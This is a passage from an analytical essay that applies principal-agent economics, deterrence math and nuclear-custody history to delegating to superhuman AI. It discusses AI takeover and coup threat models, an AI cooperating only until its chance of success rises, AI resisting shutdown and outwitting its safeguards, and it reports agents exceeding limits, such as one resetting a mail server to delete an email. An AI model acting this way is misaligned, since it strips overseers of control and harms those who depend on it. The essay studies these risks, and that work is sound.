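Suppose an accountant could steal $104,000, the median loss in the fraud survey, and prison and a ruined career would be as bad for him as losing $500,000. The threat deters him if his chance of getting caught is above about 17%. If he could steal $1,457,000, the mean loss, the chance would have to be above about 74%. A more capable agent may be harder to deter because it may find more to steal and be harder to catch. But the principal can hire better auditors, which brings the chance of getting caught back up.

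The formula treats the penalty as something that still exists after the betrayal. A general who overthrows the government commits his crime in public, so everybody knows who did it. But if he wins, he commands the people who would have arrested him. What matters for deterrence is therefore the chance that he fails. If r is his chance of success, the threat deters him when

(1 − r)F > rG

An agent with even odds of pulling off a coup holds back if it fears the penalty for failure more than it wants power. If its chance of success is 90%, the penalty has to be nine times as bad as power is attractive, and at 99% it has to be 99 times as bad. Penalties are limited, because nobody can take more from an agent than everything it has. Auditors who arrive after a successful coup add nothing to deterrence, however good they are. People can only make success less likely beforehand, or choose an agent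 that doesn't want power. LeCun proposes the second option, building AI without a drive to dominate.

The inequality also explains the sudden change in Christiano's scenario. Suppose an AI system values power as much as it fears being shut down, so that G equals F. It cooperates while its chance of success is below one half and stops once the chance rises above that, even though its goals have not changed.

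Hanson replied that plenty of the literature does not assume enforceable contracts. Economists have studied agreements that hold because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. If the miner expects his $33 rent every season and discounts the future by 10% a season, his job is worth about $333 to him. He would not give it up to steal $200 of gold, but he would to steal $1,000. Carlier and Davidson doubt that the prospect of future dealings would restrain an AI that the police and the army could not control. Such a system could copy itself or coerce people to get the work done, so it would have little to gain from continuing to trade with people.

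They were more optimistic about other cases, and thought contracts could well be enforceable with AIs about as smart as people, or if other powerful AIs did the enforcing. They also argued that people who could not enforce contracts with AI would promptly notice and stop using it. One reader objected that this assumes people can find out by trial and error. People could not learn this way from an AI that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped.

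*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses a milder, legal version of the enforcement problem, in which people and firms cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets runs a 2% risk of an accident that would do $100 million of damage, and could halve that risk for $50,000. Halving the risk would save society $1 million on average. But a court cannot take more than the firm's $1 million, so the firm itself would save only $10,000 on average and is better off not spending the money.

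Similarly, the miner earns a rent because the owner can't collect a fine from him. If she could fine him $33 for a poor season and pay him $67 for gold, he would still work hard, and his average pay would fall to the $33 that his effort costs him.

A judgment-proof firm faces too small a penalty because it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Lawmakers can require such a firm to carry insurance or hold more assets, and a court will still exist after an accident to make it pay. After an AI successfully seized power, nobody could impose a penalty. Making an AI company liable for its systems gives it a reason to take care, but the company is itself judgment-proof for any disaster that costs more than it owns. If the disaster also removed the courts, nobody could collect even what the company does own.

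### Which human remedies carry over to AI agents

Hanson wrote before companies sold AI agents that could act on their own. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025. Scholars have since examined which remedies for human agents also work for AI agents.

Of the tools for managing human agents, incentive pay transfers least well to AI agents. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents do not necessarily care about money. Developers might be able to build an agent that valued its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. To reward an agent with something other than money, the principal would have to understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to human-style incentives, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come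 from incompetence, which incentive pay would not fix.

Legal penalties have the same weakness. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that liability can't deter an AI agent because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Courts could hold companies responsible instead, but when different companies train the model, run it and build the product, it is hard to prove whose decision caused the harm. For some kinds of harm, the paper suggests strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove fault.

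Monitoring still works, but it is getting more expensive relative to automation. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, but the cost of verifying the result can't fall as fast because verification takes human time. This widens the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check, which would lower q in the deterrence formula. Other AI systems could do the checking, which Kolt considers promising but potentially perilous, since the monitors may fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

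Limits on what an agent may do look more useful than incentive pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts built-in constraints as a form of bonding, and names bonding and monitoring as the remedies that remain once incentive pay has failed. Rauba and colleagues are the most hopeful about borrowing from economics. They recommend monitoring agents that hide their actions and giving them feedback on outcomes, and screening agents that hide their motives. In their framework, the designer of a delegation system chooses which outcomes are possible and which rewards and penalties follow. With AI, restricting the outcomes should be easier than setting the rewards and penalties, because the designer doesn't need to know what the agent wants.

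But a restriction works only if the agent can't get around it. Carlier and Davidson note that economists who study how a principal should limit an agent's choices assume the limits will hold. Current agents don't always respect limits, even when they recognise them. Cheong and colleagues describe one that recognised it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request involving files, but carried it out anyway. Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

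The usual last resort with a human agent is to dismiss them. The equivalent for an AI agent is to switch it off, which Kolt warns may be too disruptive when a lot depends on the agent, and may fail if the agent can resist. Training agents to value their freedom, so that the threat of losing it deters them, could make them more likely to resist being switched off.

### How far this supports P1 and bears on P4

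The economics of delegation supports P1 fairly well. It explains how a principal can profit from an agent who knows more than she does and cares only about himself, and why the agent's share of the gains is often modest. The support is strongest when the principal knows roughly what the agent could do and somebody can hold the agent to the contract. It is much weaker when the principal reasons less well than the agent, because economists have hardly studied such cases.

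The economics of delegation provides little evidence for or against P4. Most of the models assume that the enforcer survives whatever the agent does, so the modest losses they predict can't show whether an AI could remove the enforcer. Hanson is right that people who believe P4 need to argue for it, and they will need evidence about what AI systems could do and who could stop them.

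## What counts as unrecoverable, and for whom

P4 concerns a failure that nobody could correct. Correcting a failure has four requirements:

- Someone notices it. The client of an accountant whose entries no auditor can detect will go on losing money.
- Someone still wants to correct it. A business partner who shares in the stolen money may see the theft and do nothing.
- That party has the power to correct it. A deposed president knows exactly who deposed him, but the army no longer takes his orders.
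- There is enough time. By the time Barings' managers understood their losses, they could stop the trading but not save the bank.

A failure is unrecoverable if any of these requirements is missing for good. Recovery doesn't require getting everything back, which few of the organisations in the fraud survey did. If it meant undoing all the harm, every failure that killed someone would be unrecoverable, and the word wouldn't help us tell disasters apart.

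### Large, long and final

A failure can be enormous and still leave people able to recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everybody. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much greater one between the two wars. With eight billion people alive, the first war would leave about 80 million survivors, whose descendants could have a billion years on a habitable planet. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes this passage and adds that one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation. Anyone who thinks a collapse would be permanent therefore has to explain why the survivors would not rebuild.

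Long failures are harder to classify. Suppose a military government has a 2% chance of losing power each year. It will probably last for decades, but it has about an 87% chance of falling within a century and is almost certain to fall eventually. Now suppose a second government's yearly chance of falling starts at 2% but shrinks by a tenth every year, because it keeps getting better at finding its opponents. The chance that it never falls is about 82%. Both governments would probably survive their first few years, so an observer could not tell from their survival which one was likely to be permanent.

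### Final for one party but not for another

In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt acquired about a thousand mamluks, slave soldiers whom their masters trained, freed and expected to stay loyal. He paid them with land revenues taken from his predecessors' commanders, and they came to dominate the army. He died in 1249 during a French invasion. The mamluks helped defeat the French, but al-Salih's son and heir, Turanshah, began to promote his own followers over them, and in May 1250 mamluk officers murdered him. They and their successors ruled Egypt until the Ottomans took Cairo in 1517.

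Al-Salih's family, the Ayyubids, knew what had happened and had years to respond. One of them, al-Mughith Umar, tried and failed to conquer Egypt in 1257 and again in 1258, with help from mamluks who had fallen out with the new rulers. The family lacked the power to correct the failure, partly because it needed to defeat soldiers it had bought and trained.

Egypt itself did well. The mamluks routed a Mongol army in 1260, and under their rule Cairo became larger and richer than it had ever been. The Ottomans eventually overthrew the mamluks but kept Egypt for themselves, so the Ayyubids did not get their throne back.

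Dictatorships that outlast a generation raise the same difficulty. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after two generations, largely because their rulers needed an educated population and the rule of law. Both countries recovered, but many people who had lost their freedom died first. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and nobody yet knows whether it will recover.

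Whether a loss is final therefore depends on whose loss it is:

| Party | A loss that was final for it | Who could still act afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | The Ayyubids' loss of Egypt in 1250 | Egypt's new rulers and its neighbors |
| The institution | The collapse of Barings in 1995 | Other banks, courts and regulators |
| The state | The Ottoman conquest of the Mamluk state in 1517 | The Ottomans and other states |
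| Humanity | None so far | Nobody |

This weakens P3, the premise that someone remains able to notice and correct each failure. Failures of human delegation are sometimes unrecoverable for the principal. The claim that society survives them assumes that somebody outside the failed arrangement still has money, soldiers or a court. France regained its independence after 1940 because its allies were still fighting. An outsider who removes a disloyal agent may also have no interest in helping the principal, as the Ayyubids found.

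For an ordinary owner or patient, P3 is still mostly good news, since courts and competitors usually exist and sometimes help. But if humanity as a whole delegates to superhuman AI, humanity is the principal, and its position would be closer to the Ayyubids' than to Egypt's.

### When the loss is humanity's

Philosophers call a final loss for humanity an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Bostrom classes one person's death as "crushing", his worst category of severity. An existential catastrophe is at least as severe, and it affects all or almost all future generations rather than one person.

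*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a "failed world with no way back". It excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could eventually emerge from them. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also finds that a definition limited to extinction would miss some outcomes that matter.

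These definitions don't quite match the question in P4. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. If AI systems took over from people and built a flourishing civilisation, people would have lost control for good, but Bostrom would not have to call it an existential catastrophe. He would call it one if the machines had no conscious experience, because there might then be nobody to enjoy what they built. Ord likewise says that his focus on humanity does not exclude its successors (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). P4 is about whether people could correct a failure, so here an unrecoverable failure for humanity means one from which human beings cannot recover.

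Ord agrees with Bostrom that trial and error cannot manage existential risks, which allow no second chances and so require foresight. Bostrom traced people's attitudes to risk to disasters such as epidemics, earthquakes and the Chernobyl accident, which harmed some people but left others to draw lessons. Ord is not very confident in trial and error even for smaller disasters. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he says it works only while people vividly remember the last error, often for no more than a couple of election cycles.

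Bostrom warns that governments could use speculative risks to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies, and that clumsy attempts at prevention could increase existential risk overall. For instance, worldwide surveillance strict enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI might keep a repressive government in power permanently.

### Who would be outside the failure

If an AI system fails inside one company or one country, many people outside it can respond. But an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could by definition disempower everyone, so no human outsider could stop it. With superhuman AI, there will therefore be people outside the failure who can respond only if no system, or set of systems acting together, gains that advantage.

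Outsiders could come from other countries. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, because their institutions have different histories. He therefore doubts that a loss of control would be global and permanent. But different rules help only if the countries that keep control of their AI can hold out against those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries that rely least on people could become the most powerful, in which case the more careful ones would struggle to rescue anyone.

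Other AI systems might also stop one that turned against people, but only if they were different enough not to fail for the same reason at the same time, and only if they acted on people's behalf. An AI that defeated a rival could keep control for itself, which would not help humanity. The Ottomans did this when they defeated the Mamluks, who had overthrown the Ayyubids, and did not return the Ayyubids to power.

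### Losing control in small steps

P4 refers to a single failure, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control permanently without one. They think governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but perhaps more because these institutions need human work. In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and healthy. It also has to be careful how it treats the people its soldiers come from, because soldiers can refuse orders.

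AI could remove these reasons one at a time. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have. As more companies do this, the government collects less tax from workers and more from AI profits. Unemployed voters ask for a share of the money, and the government may give it generously, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens for a similar reason. Meanwhile, AI companies use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions. Everyone involved follows ordinary incentives, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked.

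All four requirements for recovery could weaken along the way. A booming economy could keep people from noticing that they have less influence over it. AI friends, or news and entertainment made by AI, could change what they want. Strikes have little force against an employer who doesn't need workers, and automated police could break up protests. Competition also leaves little time to reconsider, because whoever pauses falls behind.

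Jedlička objects that this story makes people too passive. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. He expects more resistance this time because many of the workers at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

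He is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but his examples don't show that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that workers will lose this kind of leverage. Resistance therefore has a much better chance early on.

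*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response published online, asks whether people could deal with these problems as they emerge. An AI takeover or a coup may become apparent only when it is too late, and powerful AIs or people would be pushing hard to make it succeed. A slow loss of influence gives more warning. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, and suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The disagreement is about whether people would act on such warnings in time to change course, even though each step in the loss of influence was profitable.

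The same response argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that really shared their goals might run things better and even give them more effective control. An irreversible handover to such an AI would not be a failure. But people would have to judge correctly beforehand whether the AI shared their goals, because they could not undo the handover.

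### Coups that need fewer people

An AI could also contribute to an unrecoverable failure by obeying the wrong person. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the risk that one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects, and that such coups could happen even in established democracies.

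Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him and civil servants to carry out his decisions. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each of whom has an independent 5% chance of refusing and warning the government. The chance that none of them does is about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number needed to five, the chance rises to about 77%. These figures exaggerate the protection that comes from needing many people, because real plotters choose people they trust and soldiers often wait to see which side is winning. But they show why it matters how many people a coup requires.

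A ruler also needs people after the coup. His soldiers can change sides, and his officials can quietly stop cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues count this dependence, along with the threat of an uprising or another coup, among the checks on even the worst governments. If AI did the work of the soldiers and officials, the yearly chance of overthrow could shrink towards zero, as it did for the second military government in the example. Bostrom similarly suggests that constant surveillance and mind-altering drugs might make a regime impossible to overthrow. At first such a coup might be final only for one country's citizens, with other countries still free to act. It would be final for humanity only if the ruler could defeat or control those countries too.

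The ruler might not stay in charge. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that anyone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI to do it, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power from the ruler. Al-Salih took a similar risk when he strengthened his mamluks at the expense of the old commanders, and the mamluks killed his heir within a year of his death.

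## Human delegations in which one failure is already treated as intolerable

A government that gives nuclear weapons to its soldiers takes a risk like al-Salih's, with far more at stake. One unauthorised launch could destroy a city or start a war, so nobody weighs the losses against the cost of prevention to set a tolerable rate of such launches. Humanity might well recover from such a war, but custody of nuclear weapons is the closest people have come to the situation in P4. Governments have spent about 80 years working out how to delegate when good average performance is not enough.

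### Always and never

According to Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, policymakers after the Second World War wanted weapons that would always work if called upon but never detonate because of an accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Engineers call this the always/never requirement.

The two demands conflict. Suppose an officer has a 1% chance of failing to launch on a valid order, and a one in 1,000 chance each year of trying to launch without one. A second officer changes both risks, in ways that depend on whether the weapon needs both of them or only one:

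| Who can launch | Chance of failing on a valid order | Yearly chance of an unauthorised launch |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two officers, who must both act | About 2% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two officers, either of whom can act | 0.01% | About 1 in 500 |

The figure of one in a million assumes that the officers fail independently. A convincing forged order, for example, could fool both of them.

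American forces follow a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. In missile launch centres, the switches are too far apart for one person to turn them all at once. The rule does not cover the decision to use the weapons, since the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

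*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) divides the work of protecting nuclear weapons into safety, security and use control, which roughly guard against accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Use control was still crude in late 1960, when German fighter-bombers in West Germany carried American nuclear bombs. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) describes how a senior staff member from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised an American soldier there to shoot at the bombs if he ever feared that somebody was about to misuse them. Soon afterwards, the United States began to fit weapons with coded locks and kept the codes from the soldiers who held the weapons.

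### Choosing and watching the custodians

Members of the American armed forces may work with nuclear weapons only if commanders certify them under the Personnel Reliability Program. Commanders can later suspend or remove them. The grounds include illness, drug use, crime, security violations, unpaid debts and unexplained wealth. At the end of 2016 the program had 10,603 certified members, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). Another 36,464 Air Force security personnel were certified under a separate standard for carrying firearms.

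In the late 1970s, when the program covered nearly 120,000 people, commanders removed roughly 5,000 of them a year. The removals show that commanders acted on problems, but also that each year thousands of people who had passed the screening were found unsuitable after gaining access to nuclear weapons.

Watching people this closely has drawbacks. After a series of incidents in the nuclear forces, the Secretary of Defense ordered two reviews in 2014. According to GAO, the reviewers found that the reliability programs were too complex and that frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more concerned with passing the next inspection than with whether their people were reliable. The department has since simplified the rules.

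Guards have also failed to protect nuclear material. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant. In 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, which might have been enough for a bomb. A two-person rule is weak against such groups, and about a tenth of the insider crimes in one database involved a conspiracy.

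### Whether more safeguards mean fewer accidents

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where the work is dangerous but serious accidents are rare. They concluded that an organisation can become highly reliable if its leaders put safety first, its staff train constantly and learn from small errors, and people back each other up. If they are right, an organisation with inadequate safeguards can become more reliable by adding more.

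The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this view against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), alongside Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan thought the history fitted Perrow's theory better. He argued that backups make a system more complicated, can hide faults, and tempt people to take bigger risks because they feel protected.

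The crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 illustrates the argument. The plane was there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders would know whether an attack had destroyed it, but it was also carrying four hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked, so the backup could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

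Another of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

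Extra guards can add to the danger because any of them might be a traitor. If one guard in 1,000 would betray his employer, and one traitor is enough, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing a traitor and a site with 100 guards has about a 10% chance. Extra guards are worth having only if they stop more attacks than they commit. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, officials brought in more guards to protect her home from outsiders, but two of her own bodyguards killed her. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

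They also describe how frequent false alarms helped three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reach a building full of weapons-grade uranium at the Y-12 site in Tennessee in 2012. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking every alarm. Y-12 had earlier scored "outstanding" in mock attacks, but investigators found in 2004 that the security company's managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target.

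The Berkeley researchers could fairly reply that they were not describing organisations with unchecked alarms and rigged tests. But a government has to know which kind of organisation it has, and at Y-12 the evidence for judging that came from the people being tested.

### A pilot and a scientist

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. About half a minute later his co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The co-pilot kept the door locked while people outside knocked and then pounded on it. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

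Screening had found the co-pilot's illness. The *Final Report* (2016) from BEA, the French accident investigation agency, states that he had suffered severe depression in 2008 and 2009. Doctors renewed his medical certificate every year on the condition that it would lapse if the depression came back, but they did not require regular checks by a psychiatrist. His symptoms returned in December 2014, and two weeks before the crash a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Nobody told the airline or the aviation authorities. German law could punish doctors for breaking confidentiality and gave them no clear guidance on when public safety came first, and the co-pilot probably feared losing his career.

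Rescue was then impossible because, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines had installed cockpit doors strong enough to keep hijackers out. BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

Within three days EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot leaves, a flight attendant can come in and open the door if something goes wrong. In EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016), pilots, airlines and others reported side effects such as weaker security, distraction, and more work and stress for cabin crew. In a sample that limited the weight of individual pilots, 165 of 268 respondents thought the measures were not effective and appropriate, while 81 thought they were. EASA then let airlines decide, and German airlines dropped the rule in 2017 because they believed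 it created other risks, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017).

In May 2026 EASA again recommended having two people in the cockpit. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) emphasises the danger that a pilot left alone might fall ill, and cites experience from the United States, China, Japan and some European airlines. EASA found that the risks added by the rule did not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. This later experience deserves more weight than the 2016 responses, which were mostly opinions.

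A second person can't always prevent a disaster. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc plane deliberately flew it into the ground, killing 44 people, and his co-pilot could not stop him. The second person can also cause the danger. Digital Journal's *How airlines try to make sure pilots are safe to fly* (2026) reports that, according to Israeli officials, a flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv.

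Stricter medical screening can backfire too. In a study of 5,170 American and Canadian pilots, described by Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, 56% had at some point avoided health care because they feared losing their flying status. A regulator that grounds more pilots may therefore learn less about those who keep flying. In September 2026 the US Senate passed two bills meant to reduce the stigma around mental health in aviation and clarify which medicines pilots may take, according to *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation* (Daleo, 2026). The armed forces have also tried to reduce the incentive to hide problems. Under an older Department of Defense directive, removal from nuclear duties is neither a punishment nor grounds for one.

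The other case is the anthrax letters of September and October 2001, when somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's biodefense institute, had sent the letters, acting alone.

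Investigators took until 2007 to trace the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. They had earlier publicly suspected Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute, whom they later cleared. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

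Ivins's emails from before the attacks describe worsening mental health problems. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later studied his medical records and concluded that his history would have given the army grounds to bar him from the work if anyone had looked into it properly. Checking his loyalty would not have been enough. Bunn and Sagan think he mainly wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax, which would have helped his career and brought money into his field, and probably did not intend to kill many people.

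After the attacks, Congress required the FBI to check people who handle dangerous pathogens, and the army set up a reliability program for its biological laboratories. But the government also spent far more on biodefense, and more laboratories began to work with these pathogens, which gave more people the kind of access Ivins had.

In both cases somebody had seen warning signs, which Bunn and Sagan find is common. They cite a study of insider computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. People often fail to act because reporting a concern gets them into trouble, or because they assume somebody else will deal with the problem.

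### Skill or luck

No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident or without authorisation, though several countries have held them for decades, at times with tens of thousands between them. This may show that people can delegate at extremely low failure rates when they try hard enough, or they may have been lucky over a short period. A clean record can't easily show which explanation is right, partly because the worst failures would leave few people to record them.

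In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. That switch worked, but several other safeguards on the same bomb failed during the fall, so the safeguards together gave less protection than their number suggested. At Volk Field the last safeguard was a man in a car, who was not part of the system's design.

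Commanders and engineers made nuclear weapons safer, but they also reduced the risk by delegating less. After the Thule crash, the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air on routine alert. Far fewer people are certified to work with nuclear weapons now than in the 1970s. The record is good evidence that a government can make unauthorised use rare when the task hardly changes and the government is willing to limit what it delegates. It is much weaker evidence about an agent whose usefulness depends on giving it more and more to do.

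### What would work with superhuman AI

Dividing power could work with AI as well. Soldiers who hold a nuclear weapon but not its code can't use it, even if they want to. A company could let one AI system design a new microbe but keep it away from the equipment needed to make one. It could also require a second party's approval, and that party doesn't always need to be as skilled as the first. A flight attendant who can't fly the plane can still open the cockpit door for the other pilot. People might keep a similar veto over a superhuman AI if the veto were simple to use and the AI could neither disable it nor talk them out of using it.

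Other parts of nuclear custody depend on the custodians being human. Two officers have separate bodies, families and debts, whereas two copies of one AI system could share the same fault or goal. An officer with two arms can't operate switches set far apart at the same time, but an AI that controlled many machines could.

Speed also matters. An officer who sees a colleague reach for a switch has time to object because both move at human speed. Even at that speed, ten minutes was not enough for people outside the cockpit to stop the co-pilot on the Germanwings flight. An AI might finish an action before anyone noticed it had started.

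The difference in ability is the hardest to overcome. The two-person rule requires each person to recognise the other's wrong steps, and people could not always do this with an AI that understood the task much better than they did. The AI might also understand the safeguards better. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI, worked in the part of the bureau that hunted spies. Bunn and Sagan describe how he searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him.

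Commanders can also suspend an officer on suspicion alone because someone else can take over the same day. Switching off an AI on suspicion alone may be too disruptive if a lot depends on it.

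## Average loss and the chance of ruin

Suppose corrupt officials cost a country 1% of its output every year. Its neighbor has honest officials, but each year they have a 1% chance of making a mistake that destroys the country. In any year that both countries begin intact, each loses 1% of that year's output on average. Over a century, the corrupt country produces 99 years' worth of output. Its neighbor has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving the century, and on average it produces about 63 years' worth.

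The yearly average doesn't show this difference because it leaves out everything a destroyed country would have produced later. But even an average that includes the later years can miss it. Suppose the corruption did lasting damage, so that output shrank by 1% every year. The corrupt country's output would then match its neighbor's average output every year, and after a century both would be down to 37% of the original level. Yet the corrupt country's people could still dismiss the officials and rebuild. Only the neighbor risks ruin, a loss that ends the series of tries, so that later gains can't make up for it.

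### Surviving one risk after another

If the chance of ruin in year i is p_i, and the risks in different years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is

S_n = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

If the yearly risk stays the same, S_n shrinks towards zero however small the risk is. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a one in 10,000 risk of ruin, which looks reasonable each time somebody takes it but leads to a 63% chance of ruin over 10,000 tries.

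A country has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risks add up to a finite total. Because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), S_n is at most e^(−(p_1 + … + p_n)), which falls to zero if the total grows without limit. If the total is finite, the risks eventually become small enough that 1 − p is at least e^(−2p), which keeps S_n from falling to zero as long as ruin is not certain in any single year. For the military government whose yearly risk of falling kept shrinking, the risks added up to 0.2, so it had about an 82% chance of lasting forever.

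This condition matters less over any period people plan for. Suppose a country's risk of falling is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so the country will certainly fall one day, but it has about a 95% chance of lasting a century and an 87% chance of lasting a million years.

Gamblers face a related problem, known as gambler's ruin. Suppose a gambler with $10 bets $1 at a time against a casino that never runs out of money. If he has an even chance of winning each bet, his average gain is zero, but his money goes up and down until it hits zero and he has to stop. Even if he wins 51% of the time, his chance of eventually losing everything is (0.49/0.51)^10, or about 67%. Starting with $100 reduces that to about 2%. Good odds protect him only if each bet is small compared with the money he has.

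At the other extreme, a gambler might bet everything he has each time, with a 60% chance of doubling it. His average wealth grows by 20% with every bet and is about six times as large after ten. But he has a 99.4% chance of being broke by then. The whole average comes from the other 0.6% of cases, in which he has 1,024 times his original money.

Most human delegation resembles the small bets, since one company's ruin leaves the others in business. If P4 is right, delegating to superhuman AI could mean betting everything at once. Good average returns would then be weak evidence about the chance of losing everything.

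### Raising the stakes a million times

When $5 million was at stake, the company in the earlier example spent $1.61 million on checks and accepted a one in five chance of theft. If a single betrayal could cost it $5 trillion, a million times as much, then by the same formula it should spend about $15.4 million (ln 5,000,000 ≈ 15.4). The accepted chance of betrayal falls to one in five million, while the expected loss remains $1 million a year. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning therefore leads to much more caution when the stakes are higher, without any special rule for disasters.

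With this much at stake, the result changes a great deal if the checks become less effective, or stop working below some level of risk (s is the yearly spending in millions of dollars):

| How checks work, with $5 trillion at stake | Best yearly spending | Accepted yearly chance of betrayal | Expected yearly loss from betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each $1 million removes 63% of the remaining risk | $15.4 million | 1 in 5 million | $1 million |
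| The risk is 1/(1 + s), so halving it means roughly doubling the spending | $2.2 billion | 1 in 2,236 | $2.2 billion |
| Each $1 million removes 63%, but the risk never falls below 1 in 1,000 | $6.9 million | 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion |

In the last case, the company can't reduce the risk further by spending more. According to the formula, it should still hire the agent if the agent is worth $10 billion a year, despite about a 10% chance of disaster within a century. That may be reasonable for a company that could survive the disaster, but the formula leaves out the later years that a destroyed company would lose.

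### Agents that fail together

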